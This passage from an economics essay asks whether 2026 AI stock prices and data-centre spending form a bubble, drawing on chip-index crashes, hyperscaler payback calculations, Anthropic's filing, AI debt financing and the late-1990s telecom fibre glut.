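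Crashes were more likely after larger rises. Industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points crashed in 20% of cases, compared with 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Is it possible to identify bubbles* (2017), a randomly chosen two-year period since 1928 had a 14% chance of containing a crash. Results were similar in 31 other countries, where there were 53 crashes after 107 steep rises.

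Even so, selling after a steep rise was not a profitable rule. Across all 40 cases, the industries gained 7% on average in the following year but had lost that gain by the end of the second. Those that did not crash gained 46% in two years, which offset the losses of the others. In the cases that crashed, prices rose a further 30% on average before peaking about six months after the doubling. An investor who correctly spotted the bubble could still have lost money by betting against it straight away.

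Greenwood and colleagues also compared the rises that crashed with those that didn't. The ones that crashed were more likely to have become more volatile, accelerated late, and come with heavy sales of new shares and larger gains for young companies than for old ones. Revenue growth did not distinguish the two groups in the American data, so strong revenue, a common argument against an AI bubble, offered little protection against a crash in past industry booms.

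The 53% is best treated as approximate because the 40 cases include several industries caught up in the same boom, such as cars, chemicals and utilities before 1929, and so provide fewer than 40 separate pieces of evidence. Richardson (2018), in slides on the paper, noted that a very large fall in share prices also predicts a higher chance of a crash. He suggested that both are simply signs that an industry has become volatile. Greenwood and colleagues had already argued that the increase in crashes is larger than past volatility would predict. If Richardson is right, a steep rise is little evidence of overpricing, although shareholders still face the higher risk of a crash.

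### The chip shares in 2026

The Philadelphia chip index, which covers 30 companies, closed 2025 at 7,083. It fell to a low in March after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, then rose 105% to a record close of 14,634.72 on 22 June. By then it had almost certainly met the conditions that *Bubbles for Fama* sets for a steep rise, which would put the historical chance of a crash at about half or more.

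By 17 July the index was more than 20% below the record. That week the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Chips Stocks Sink Into Bear Market As 105% AI Rally Fizzles* reported that investors compared the shock to the one caused a year earlier by another Chinese developer, DeepSeek. If good models can be cheap, AI companies may earn less from them, which weakens the case for spending so much on chips. AI shares fell partly because AI had become more capable. Samsung's shares dropped even after it reported a 19-fold rise in quarterly profit, and TSMC's fell more than 7% in the week it raised its revenue forecast.

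Some companies' shares recovered, and AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, reached a record high on 6 October. The index then lost more than 10% in both October and November, its first consecutive monthly losses of that size since 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). On 5 November it fell 12.25% in a day. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, including in states that opposed new data centres, and investors expected tighter rules to slow construction.

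A week later, on 12 November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after press reports about his personal relationships and the start of a board inquiry. Nvidia's shares fell 14.3% during the day but closed only 4.34% lower, according to Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026). Shares in AMD and Broadcom rose at first because traders expected them to win business from Nvidia. Nvidia reported strong results the following week, but they did not steady the market.

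Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November at $83. Many investors had hoped the listing would revive enthusiasm for AI. The next day its shares fell 8.5% to $88.91, still above the listing price, and the chip index lost 10.7%. UDN's *AI泡沫爆了嗎？* (2026), a report from Taiwan, put the index's loss for the week at 17.1%, the worst since September 2001. It also included new American limits on chip exports to China among the causes.

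Nvidia reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Its shares jumped 31.5% and the index rose 14%. *Halbleiter-Crash* (2026), an article for German investors, attributed part of Monday's jump to short sellers, who had bet on a lower price and had to buy shares to limit their losses. The index lost three-quarters of its gain over the next two days. All 30 of its members fell on Tuesday, after the American government barred one of Nvidia's customers from buying advanced chips.

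| Closing date, 2026 | Chip index | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | – |
| 29 October | 11,518 | 21% |
| 13 November | 10,146 | 31% |
| 20 November | about 8,408 | 43% |
| 24 November | 8,833 | 40% |
| 25 November | 8,708 | 41% |
| 3 December | 10,002 | 32% |
| 4 December | 9,362 | 36% |

Whether this was a crash by the standard of *Bubbles for Fama* depends on which prices are used. The index closed more than 40% below its record, the paper's threshold, on 20 November and again on 25 November. During trading on 25 November it touched 8,129, or 44% below the record, which probably explains why CNA reported a larger fall than the closing price shows. But *Bubbles for Fama* uses monthly returns. On 27 November, the last Friday of the month, the index closed 37% below its record, so a calculation from month-end figures would probably fall just short of the threshold.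 The paper's two-year window for a crash has also not ended. In 17 of its 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month.

Investors' results also depend on when they bought. Someone who bought the index at the June peak had lost 36% by 4 December, while someone who had held it since the start of the year was still 32% ahead.

### Interest rates, politics and AI

Higher interest rates can lower AI share prices on their own, but they don't explain the timing of the July fall. Bloomberg's *Chip Stocks Slide Into Bear Market in AI Unwind* reported that the yield on ten-year American government bonds was little changed on 17 July, at 4.55%. Rates were a more plausible cause in late November. Inflation on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure was 3.3%, slightly above forecasts, and traders expected the Fed to raise rates before the end of the year. But chip shares declined on 25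 November even though bond yields fell.

Rates alone also do not easily explain the size of the fall. In the earlier example, raising the discount rate by two percentage points cut the firm's value by a quarter. The chip index lost more than a third, and the Federal Reserve usually raises rates by a quarter of a point at a time. Rates would also have affected growth companies of every kind, but this fall was concentrated. AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop* noted that even among chip companies, the older types did better on 25 November. Texas Instruments, which makes simpler chips for industry, gained 4.55% while Micron lost 4.53%.

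Political causes are harder to separate from AI. The proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners would affect much of the economy. Export limits and opposition to data centres reduce how many AI chips companies can sell, so they lower the fundamental value of chip makers even if the technology meets every expectation. Huang's departure was specific to Nvidia, but the whole index jumped 14% when he returned, which suggests that investors thought much of the industry depended on him. Nvidia finances many of the companies that buy its chips, and those companies' shares had fallen heavily when he left.

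Some of the bad news was about AI's finances. Kimi K3 raised doubts about how much developers could charge, and lenders were demanding more to finance technology companies as borrowing for data centres grew. These concerns pushed prices down within the same few weeks as the elections, the scandal and the tariffs, so nobody can say how much of the fall each caused.

### A burst bubble, a small one, or cheap shares

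James Mackintosh of The Wall Street Journal, in a column that Mint (2026) also published, compared the fall with the one in 2000. He measured how far the shares of technology companies trading in both years had dropped from their highs. Nvidia had lost 48% in 2026 and 62% by the end of 2000, Oracle 60% and 37%, and Cisco 30% and 52%. Across the seven companies he listed, the average fall was 51% in 2026 and 52% in 2000.

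The match is inexact. The list leaves out the dot-coms that went bankrupt, so it understates the damage in 2000. Its 2026 figures also come from one bad day, about 20 November. By 25 November, after Huang's return, Nvidia was only about 38% below its high. The 2000 crash became so costly because the economy then went into recession and Cisco, already down by half, halved again in the first three months of 2001. Mackintosh observes that the American economy still looked robust in November 2026.

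He concludes that the AI bubble may already have burst, but only if it was a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their chips. The price patterns support him. Micron almost quadrupled in three months and then lost more than half its value. CoreWeave, a Nvidia-backed company that rents out computing power, more than quadrupled after its 2025 listing and then lost the entire gain. In South Korea, small investors borrowed to buy memory-chip shares just as they peaked. He adds that lower share prices may lead companies to cut investment, which would hurt their suppliers and lenders and reduce demand further. He thinks it is impossible to know whether a larger bubble is deflating.

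A small, local bubble fits some of the earlier evidence. Sarkar and Wells found explosive prices mostly among chip and infrastructure companies, and Wang and Chen concluded in May that AI was a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". But Wang and Chen also thought the largest chip companies were well supported by their sales, and chip companies' shares were then among those that fell the most.

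The warnings about individual shares had a mixed record too. Of the three episodes that Sarkar and Wells thought were still running, Micron's ended in a crash. TSMC's American shares closed at $342 on 25 November, above the level of about $300 they had reached the previous December. Alphabet held up well enough to overtake Nvidia in market value. The method could not have flagged Nvidia in 2026, because it allows only one bubble per company and had already identified Nvidia's in 2024.

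Many investors thought the fall ended a period of excessive prices. In July James Abate of the fund manager Horizon Investments said that prices had risen too far, although the businesses were still improving. Others saw healthy companies whose shares now cost less. Angelo Kourkafas of the broker Edward Jones pointed out that month that earnings showed no slowdown in demand, and later results supported the optimists' view. AMD's sales grew 44.7% in the quarter to September, and its management expected growth of more than 80% in 2027.

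The best evidence for the optimists is Nvidia's share price relative to its expected profits. When Huang resigned, the company was worth about 12 times the earnings that analysts forecast for the next 12 months, the lowest ratio since November 2012, according to Khaleej Times' *Global AI stocks sink as Nvidia CEO's exit deepens sector selloff* (2026). For a company that pays out all its earnings to investors who require a 10% annual return, that price is fair if earnings grow 1.7% a year after the first year, so a buyer did not need to expect rapid exponential growth.

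The buyer did need to believe the forecast for the first year and expect that profits would not fall afterwards. Chip makers' profits rise and fall with their customers' orders, so their shares can look cheapest just before earnings drop. Analysts can also be slow to change their minds. The bank BNP Paribas cut its target price for Micron from $1,700 to $775 only in late November, after the shares had lost more than half their value. A low ratio may mean that Nvidia was cheap, or that investors no longer believed the forecasts.

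AMD makes the same kind of product, but its share price in the same month implied very different expectations. IBTimes Australia's *AMD Stock Tumbles 8% For A Second Straight Day* (2026) put the shares at 88.7 times the past year's earnings on 24 November, even after a 36% fall from their October record. The ratio would be lower on forecast earnings, but a buyer at that price was still relying on years of fast growth.

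Both prices depend on whether AI companies can keep paying for chips. On 4 December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and almost 20% below the company's target. Ehsan explains that one customer's sales could move the whole chip index because revenue from AI services pays for data centres, whose operators order the chips.

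## What company accounts show: spending, revenue and debt

Odlyzko's test of the Railway Mania, applied to AI, starts with what companies are spending on data centres, which their customers must eventually repay. Companies report that spending fairly precisely in their published results. A short calculation gives the revenue needed to justify it, but the answer depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful.

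### The revenue that one year's spending needs

Revenue from a data centre first has to pay for electricity, staff and other running costs. What remains must repay the cost of the equipment before it becomes obsolete, and give investors a return while they wait. Let K be the amount spent, L the number of years the equipment lasts, r the return that investors require, and m the margin, meaning the share of revenue left after running costs. If revenue is the same every year, the amount needed each year is

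R = (K/m) × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−L))

Apart from the margin, this is the formula for the yearly payment on a loan. Suppose a chip costs 100 and lasts six years, and investors want a 10% annual return. The chip must bring in about 23 a year after running costs. At a 60% margin, that requires about 38 a year in revenue. If the chip lasts only three years, it requires about 67.

Depreciation spreads the purchase price of equipment over its expected life. A chip that cost 100 adds about 17 a year to expenses over six years, or 33 a year over three. Managers estimate the life themselves, so a company that expects six years reports higher profits for the first three years than an otherwise identical company that expects three.

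The calculation can be applied to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta and gets total planned spending of $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went into data centres with lives of seven to 40 years. The table applies that split to $730 billion and assumes that buildings last 20 years and investors require a 10% return. The two margins are also assumptions.

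| Life of chips and servers | Depreciation a year | Revenue needed a year, 60% margin | Revenue needed a year, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $92 billion | $232 billion | $347 billion |
| 5 years | $108 billion | $259 billion | $388 billion |
| 4 years | $131 billion | $300 billion | $449 billion |
| 3 years | $171 billion | $368 billion | $552 billion |

Cutting the life of the chips from six years to three raises the revenue needed by 59%. Cutting the margin from 60% to 40% raises it by half. The required return matters much less, since raising it from 10% to 12% adds only $18 billion to the first figure in the revenue column.

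These figures cover a single year's purchases. If the companies spent the same amount in each of three years, they would need to earn about $695 billion a year with chips that last six years, and $1.1 trillion with chips that last three. Each year of delay before a data centre opens adds another 10%. However, some of the $730 billion pays for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services, so AI does not have to earn all of it.

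Nobody yet knows which row of the table is right. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) described the evidence on chip life as mixed. Customers still want older chips because new ones are scarce, which supports a long life, but rapid improvements in new chips could shorten it.

### What the hyperscalers spend and earn

The four companies spent $207 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Fitzgerald, who also counts some leases, puts the figure above $210 billion, or 84% of what the companies spent in all of 2024. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend as much as $1.16 trillion in 2027.

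Revenue is growing too. Sales at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rose 39% to $46 billion in the quarter. Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, grew 48%, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian report. Both figures combine AI sales with sales of ordinary computing and storage, and the two are hard to separate. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in October that customers who invest in AI also buy more of AWS's other services. The spending therefore brings in more revenue than AI sales alone, but less than all the cloud growth.

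Amazon's figures allow a rough test of the payback. AWS accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. At that proportion, about $143 billion of the $220 billion planned for 2026 will go to AWS. By the method above, with a 60% margin, that spending needs to bring in about $45 billion a year if chips last six years and $72 billion if they last three. AWS's quarterly revenue was about $13 billion higher than a year earlier, or $52 billion at an annual rate, and that growth is enough only if chips last six years.

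The test could be wrong in either direction, because some of last year's growth came from equipment Amazon bought before 2026 and some of the new chips only replace old ones. Jassy believes AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That would add about $74 billion in the first year, just enough to pass the test even if chips last three years.

The companies' free cash flow, which is the cash their business brings in minus capital spending, has fallen sharply even though their profits have risen. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow of $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and about minus $45 billion a year later. Meta's was negative for the first time since its shares began trading in 2012. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. Over 12 months, the total for all four dropped from $209 billion to $62 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Yet these four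 companies plus Apple, Broadcom and SpaceX earned a net profit of $141.6 billion in the quarter, 21% more than a year before.

Depreciation explains much of the difference. When a company buys a chip, it pays the full price straight away, but depreciation reduces its profit by only about a sixth of that price each year. Current profits therefore include little of the cost of current investment, and depreciation will keep rising for years even if spending stops growing.

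Strong chip sales are good evidence that companies are still building data centres, but only weak evidence that those companies' own customers will pay enough to justify the spending. *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta*, a German article for investors from November 2026, reports that Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the third quarter, $60.1 billion of it to hyperscalers.

### Revenue and losses at the model developers

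OpenAI and Anthropic sell products that run on the hyperscalers' computing power. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders know its finances mainly from press reports, one of which put its revenue at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic had to publish its accounts in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives the results up to June, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds the third quarter from a later version of the filing.

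| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.55 billion |
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion |

The best-known number in the filing is a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. About $72 billion of it involved no payment. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and when the company's valuation rose, so did the value of what it owed the holders. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, so the $80.7 billion does not show that AI loses money on its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that cash flow in the half was positive, at $3.9 billion,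 and that the notes had in effect already become shares.

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but returned to a loss in the third, even though revenue grew 47%. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) attributes this partly to higher computing costs, which reduced the revenue earned per dollar of capacity.

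Anthropic has also promised to buy or lease about $895 billion of goods and services, nearly all of it computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within 12 months. Its run rate, the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, was $81 billion at the end of October. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion from its listing and a private share sale. These two sums would cover just over a quarter of the commitments, so Anthropic needs customers or new investors to pay for the rest.

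### From cash to borrowing

Until recently, the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres from their own profits. The Bank of England dates the change to 2025, when AI companies' investment outgrew the cash their businesses produced. That December, its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure could cost more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. At the time, analysts expected the hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, but by July 2026 they had raised that forecast to more than $1 trillion.

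In its next report, on 26 November 2026, the Bank of England called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It estimated that the hyperscalers would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones article. If chip makers and data-centre operators are included, AI companies are borrowing more than the British government.

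The Bank also put the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion. This total covers Oracle and SpaceX as well as the four largest companies, and includes leases, purchase agreements and guarantees (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Alphabet alone accounted for more than a quarter of it, with $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. A company that has ordered chips for 2028 and cannot cancel must still pay for them if demand falls, much as it would have to repay a loan, although the chips may earn back their cost.

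Some of these promises are missing from company balance sheets because American accounting rules include a lease only once it begins. The credit-rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of data-centre leases at the five largest American hyperscalers at the end of 2025, of which $662 billion had not started, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That $662 billion was more than the five companies' adjusted debt.

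Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas are examples of such deals. The two sites should cost $41 billion. Meta has agreed to invest 20%, about $8 billion, and will pay rent to use them from 2028 and 2029. The other owners provide the remaining $33 billion or so and rely on Meta's rent to earn it back. In other deals, a separate company set up for one project borrows the money, and a hyperscaler supports it with a lease or a guarantee. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that Anthropic kept off its balance sheet and for which lenders were still being sought in June.

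The Bank also worried in July about the length of the loans. Lenders have tended to make loans of more than ten years, mostly to pay for buildings. A building can become outdated if it cannot house the latest chips, and then its rent may not cover the remaining debt. Chips wear out much sooner than buildings, and JP Morgan estimates that they will require over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. Lenders who prefer long loans will have to either accept short ones or take the risk that the chips lose their value before the loans are repaid.

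Bank staff modelled a 45% fall in the American share market over six quarters, caused by investors losing faith in AI's productivity and profits. The scenario, published in the July report, also assumes that companies' borrowing costs rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government debt and that the dollar weakens. In the model, British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. More expensive credit causes about half of the fall, and lower share prices about a third. British banks would cope, because they had already passed tests of more severe shocks.

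The scenario is hypothetical and gives no probability. The fall it describes applies to the whole American market, so it is far larger than the losses of late 2026, when chip shares fell steeply but major share indices lost only 4 to 6% over three months. The result also depends on government bond markets continuing to work normally, and the Bank acknowledged that the consequences could be more serious if they did not. In November it judged that trouble at one AI company had become increasingly likely to spread, though The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* noted that the recent sell-off had so far had limited effects on other markets.

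### A circular deal from start to finish

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Amazon's investment in Anthropic is a well-documented example. Amazon put $5 billion into a 2026 Anthropic funding round, according to GIC, a Singapore state investment fund. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to buying more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services (AWS) over ten years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic can therefore spend Amazon's $5 billion on AWS, and Amazon records those payments as revenue. That revenue helps to justify more data centres. Anthropic uses the computing power to sell more products, which raises the value of Amazon's stake. At Anthropic's listing price, the stake was worth more than $100 billion.

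Amazon's $5 billion covers at most 5% of what Anthropic has promised to spend, so this deal alone does little to inflate AWS's sales. The rest of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. About 11,900 outside customers paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, compared with about 1,500 at the end of 2025.

A later share sale raises more concern because some of the money will probably return to the buyers as orders. When Anthropic listed, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all supply chips or computing power to the AI industry, bought $26 billion of its shares privately. That sum equals 37% of the commitments that Anthropic must meet in the next 12 months.

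The main danger in such deals is that several losses can happen at once. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon would lose both cloud revenue and the value of its stake while it had more data centres than it could fill. Nvidia faces a similar risk because it guarantees the debts of other AI companies, which has led critics to speak of the "Bank of Nvidia", according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). A supplier that funds its customers may report strong sales until those customers can no longer pay.

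### Storm's case for a bubble

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, predicted in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI* (December 2025) that the bubble in AI data centres would burst. Storm gives four reasons. Customers will not pay enough to cover $5 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, especially if Chinese competition lowers prices. The industry will have to borrow heavily to buy chips that may be obsolete in two or three years. Shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections will prevent companies from building the data centres in time. Adding more chips and data will never make general-purpose language models reliable.

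His first two reasons are the hardest to dismiss. By the payback method above, paying back $5 trillion of spending would take about $1.6 trillion of revenue a year by 2030, even if chips last six years and the margin is 60%. If chips last only two years, paying back the hyperscalers' 2026 spending alone would take more than $500 billion of revenue a year.

Current revenue is well short of this. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $131 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing in the first half of the year. If companies like it spent the same share and rented all the capacity that the hyperscalers paid for in 2026, they would need about $420 billion a year from their own customers to cover the $232 billion in the table. That estimate errs on the high side because the hyperscalers also earn money from AI directly, through advertising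 and office software, and some of the capacity will serve ordinary cloud customers. But it leaves out the data centres they built before 2026, which also have to cover their costs.

Some of Storm's claims have not held up. He wrote that the cost of running AI models was rising faster than revenue. At Anthropic, computing costs nearly quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while revenue grew 14-fold. Computing costs then rose slightly relative to revenue in the third quarter. His claim that adding chips and data had stopped working has held up worst. The Bank of England said in July that AI models had improved faster than many experts expected. It cited the research group METR, which found that the length of software task models could complete was doubling about every four months.

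His third reason also weakens his first. If companies cannot build data centres on time, they will spend less and have less spare capacity to fill. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, a sign that capacity is scarce. Delays would still hurt companies that had already borrowed, because they would owe interest before receiving any revenue.

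The case against a bubble relies on this scarcity and on the builders' finances. Customers are using the capacity, and demand keeps even older chips in service. Most hyperscalers have low debt, high credit ratings and other businesses that could absorb losses on AI. A wave of bankruptcies among the largest companies is therefore unlikely, but their shareholders could still lose heavily, as Cisco's did after 2000. Smaller companies that borrowed to build for one or two customers are more exposed.

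### Revenue not yet earned

The two sides of this dispute largely agree about what companies have spent and earned so far. They disagree about sales in 2028 or 2030, which company accounts cannot show. For example, Anthropic's computing commitments would cost about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years. If computing still took 55% of its revenue, Anthropic would need about $163 billion a year, twice its run rate in October. The run rate rose by $10 billion, or 14%, that month. If it kept growing by 14% a month, it would reach $163 billion by about April 2027, but it would fall short if sales stalled, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

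Companies' explanations also depend on forecasts. Meta says its AI service, Muse, is expensive to run, but that the cost per unit of work will fall more than tenfold within a year, allowing Muse to become profitable once it has enough revenue. Jassy expects AWS to reach $1 trillion of revenue in the next five to ten years. Executives and their critics cannot check these predictions against this year's results.

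Buyers who paid $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others, or more than 18 times its run rate. Analysts working from the same filing disagreed widely about whether that was too much. Morningstar estimated that a share was worth $92. Melius Research set a target of $155 in two years, equivalent to about $128 today for an investor who wants a 10% annual return.

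## Internet traffic forecasts and the fibre glut

In the late 1990s telecommunications companies, like today's builders of data centres, had to spend money years before customers needed the capacity. They laid fibre-optic cable in the belief that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Andrew Odlyzko, an AT&T researcher who later studied the Railway Mania, estimated the true rate while companies were still laying cable.

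### A growth rate that used to be true

Until the end of 1994, the American government funded the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that join local networks, and kept good statistics on it. Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) report in *Growth of the Internet* that traffic roughly doubled every year from 1990 and had reached 16 terabytes (16 trillion bytes) a month by then. Web browsers and flat monthly fees then brought in the public, and traffic grew about 100-fold over 1995 and 1996, or one doubling every 110 days. In 1997 it went back to doubling about once a year.

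By late 1997 private companies ran the internet's backbones and published little data, so Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* estimated monthly traffic in several ways. Twenty million home accounts, each online for 25 hours a month at about 5,000 bits a second, would produce about 1,000 terabytes. Offices probably produced at least as much, which gave a minimum of 2,000. The main public exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, carried 1,200 terabytes. Coffman and Odlyzko guessed that this was 30% of the total, which implied 4,000. The carrier MCI reported figures equivalent to 740 terabytes and had 20 to 30% of the market, which implied 2,500 to 3,700.

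The table gives their later estimates next to what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from December 1997.

| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | – |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 31,000–50,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 390,000–630,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 5 million–8 million |

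Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold in three years, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every year. The estimates are loose, and Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" for any growth between 70% and 150% a year. The consultancy RHK thought traffic was growing by 200% a year, but even that gives only 27-fold growth in three years.

Anyone could have tested the claim with public numbers. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* starts from the traffic of late 1994 and doubles it every three months for six years. By the end, each of 500 million users would have been receiving 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most users had modems that could handle at most 28,000 bits a second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

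### From one company's estimate to an official statistic

UUNET, a subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom, ran one of the largest internet backbones. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, a Wall Street Journal article by Dreazen, traces the claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days to a 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi. The paper cited an estimate by Michael O'Dell, UUNET's chief scientist. Coffman and Odlyzko noticed that Inktomi's data stopped at the end of 1996, just as the fast growth ended.

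In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce repeated the estimate in *The Emerging Digital Economy*. The department credited it to UUNET on page 8 but stated it as fact on page 2, a few lines after admitting that reliable statistics were hard to find. The Associated Press then reported the doubling as something "the government said", although nobody had checked UUNET's estimate.

Regulators and executives kept repeating the claim of rapid doubling for years. William Kennard, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told an audience in February 2000 that traffic was doubling every 100 days, according to USINFO (2000), a US government news service. His predecessor, Reed Hundt, wrote in a book that year that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, cited the doubling to financial analysts as proof that there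 could not be enough fibre. The chairman of the London Internet Exchange also claimed that traffic doubled about every 100 days, although his organisation's website showed that its traffic took more than 200 days to double.

### What companies built

More than a dozen companies built long-distance networks in these years. Knowledge at Wharton quotes Gerald Faulhaber, a professor of management, as saying that firms laid fibre because they believed the three-month forecast. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that nobody had forced the companies to build so many redundant networks.

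Odlyzko estimates in *What caused the telecom crash* that the total length of fibre in American long-distance networks grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. Over the same period, engineers learned to send many colours of light down each fibre at once, which raised its capacity about 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

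Demand grew so little because the internet was still a small part of what the networks carried. Combining Odlyzko's growth rates for each kind of traffic gives the same fourfold figure.

| Use of long-distance networks | Share at the end of 1997 | Growth a year | Growth in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 16-fold |
| Companies' private lines and other data services | 45% | 40% | 3.8-fold |
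| Telephone calls | 45% | 10% | 1.5-fold |
| Total | 100% | – | 4-fold |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in those four years, and total demand about 2,500-fold. A 500-fold increase in capacity would have been far too small, so the companies' spending was reasonable if the forecast was right. Much of the glut came from equipment that improved faster than demand grew. Odlyzko's figures imply that without the better equipment, five times as much fibre would have roughly matched four times as much demand.

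Dreazen reported in 2002 that only 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. That figure overstates the waste. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* explains that adding spare strands to a cable is cheap, and that companies can install the expensive equipment at each end in stages. Fibre makers argued that supply and demand were much closer if one counted only fibre with equipment attached. But prices for long-distance links fell by about 70% in two years, according to Light Reading, and Dreazen reported an even steeper drop. Cheaper equipment accounts for some of the fall, but spare strands without equipment could not alone have pushed prices down so far.

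Most of the long-distance data companies filed for bankruptcy protection. PSINet did so in March 2001, Winstar in April and 360networks in June. Global Crossing followed in January 2002 with $22.4 billion in assets, then the largest telecoms bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times (2002). Investors had valued it at $50 billion two years before. WorldCom also collapsed in 2002, but its failure had causes besides the traffic forecast, since it had hidden its condition with more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities. Level 3 survived with help from a group led by Warren Buffett, but its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Odlyzko puts the money wasted on long-distance fibre at about $100 billion.

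The false growth rate also misled engineers. If demand had outrun supply, network owners would have needed to ration capacity by price and priority. Odlyzko thought this prospect distracted the industry from the quick response customers wanted. Customers got it by leasing large links and leaving them mostly idle.

### When traffic caught up

Traffic did not fill the network on any single date, because some routes were much busier than others and new equipment kept raising the capacity of each fibre. Forecasts at the time varied widely. The consultancy TeleChoice said in 2001 that unused fibre could run out by 2004 (Channel Futures, 2001), but one of its main clients, Williams Communications, owned a fibre network. Coffman and Odlyzko expected a rough balance between supply and demand "in a few years" if traffic kept doubling yearly.

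The 2.7% figure implies that traffic had to grow roughly 37-fold to fill the fibre that existed in 2002. At one doubling a year, that would take just over five years, until about 2007. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, expected growth of as little as 40% in 2003, and at that rate it would have taken almost 11 years. Companies that had borrowed to build in 1999 could not wait even five years, and both estimates are too short if better equipment kept adding capacity.

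### Why the error lasted

Backbone companies kept their traffic figures private. CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, wrote in 2001 that true growth data had taken five years to appear. In 2010 Odlyzko asked engineers what they had known at the time. His *summary on Internet traffic growth myths* reports that Genuity, a large backbone operator, decided not to publish its lower growth rate because outsiders might conclude that it was losing market share. Other companies that saw slower growth had the same reason not to publish their figures.

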